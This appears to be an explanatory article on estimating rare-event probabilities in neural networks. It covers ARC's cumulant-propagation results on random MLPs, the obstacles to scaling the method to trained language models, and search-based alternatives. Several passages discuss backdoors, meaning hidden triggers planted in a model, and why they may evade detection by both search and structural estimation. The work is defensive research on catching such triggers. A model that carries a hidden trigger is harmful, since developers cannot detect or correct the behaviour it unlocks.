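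The method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities as low as about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Naive sampling with the same budget would have a relative error of about 1,000%, and would need roughly six million samples to reach 30%. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than every baseline for probabilities down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Below that, no method did much better than always guessing zero.

The baselines included a Gaussian fitted to samples, much like GLD, and a version that also used third-order cumulants estimated from samples, but not importance sampling. An importance sampler might have done well, because gradients could probably lead it to triggers in these networks. Ordinary sampling could also find triggers, since an event with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶ occurs about twice in a million inputs. The experiment is good evidence that a method can estimate a rare probability without finding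 a trigger, but it did not include a case in which search fails.

### The gap to trained language models

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the post accompanying the paper, compares the project to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights, and ARC expects this to be much harder. Training can make particular higher-order departures from a Gaussian important, and the present method does not determine which ones to track. This fits ARC's earlier finding that tracking only means and covariances worked poorly for its small transformers.

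Depth is another obstacle. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows as the number of layers to the power K, and their experiments roughly match this. At K = 3, doubling the number of layers would multiply the squared error by eight, while sampling error does not grow with depth. The method also needs a mathematical description of the input distribution, which nobody has for the text that users send.

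They also tried using the estimates for training. A student network of width 8 learned to imitate a random teacher of width 16, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees hold only for random networks, and the student becomes less random as it learns.

Hilton describes a broader conjecture, which ARC sometimes calls the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any quantity that random sampling can estimate, some method that analyzes the problem's structure instead of sampling should do at least as well. The method may need advice that points out the relevant structure. Hilton accepts that without such advice, it may not be possible to efficiently detect a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger planted in a model.

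ARC hopes to collect the advice during training. In a theoretical post, it argues that because training selected the weights, the information that explains them must have been available to a process that used no more compute than training. No one has yet turned this argument into a method for trained language models.

The former ARC researcher doubts that anyone can estimate such a probability. The researcher's example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with a death threat. The researcher thinks a story could reach that ending in too many unlikely ways. ARC usually replies that an estimate only needs to be as well informed as the model itself. After a year at ARC, the researcher still could not explain what this standard meant.

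Search-based estimators have a much stronger record on trained language models, despite QLD's better raw scores on ARC's benchmark. Angell et al. and Yang et al. have both used them on models with billions of parameters. Hilton himself said in 2025 that search-based methods were ahead, and that ARC had not shown its principle to hold for realistic transformers.

A search also produces prompts that a developer can read to check whether the answer is really harmful and whether a user might send those prompts. An estimate based on the model's internal structure may not provide any such example and, as with QLD and GA-AMLS, can be positive even if the event never happens.

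ARC's theoretical post describes a network that computes the same random-looking bit twice and compares the results, which always match. A method that summarises each layer separately could treat the two bits as independent coin tosses and give a mismatch a probability of 50%. A search for an input that causes a mismatch would correctly find none, but a search could also find none in a model with a well-hidden trigger.
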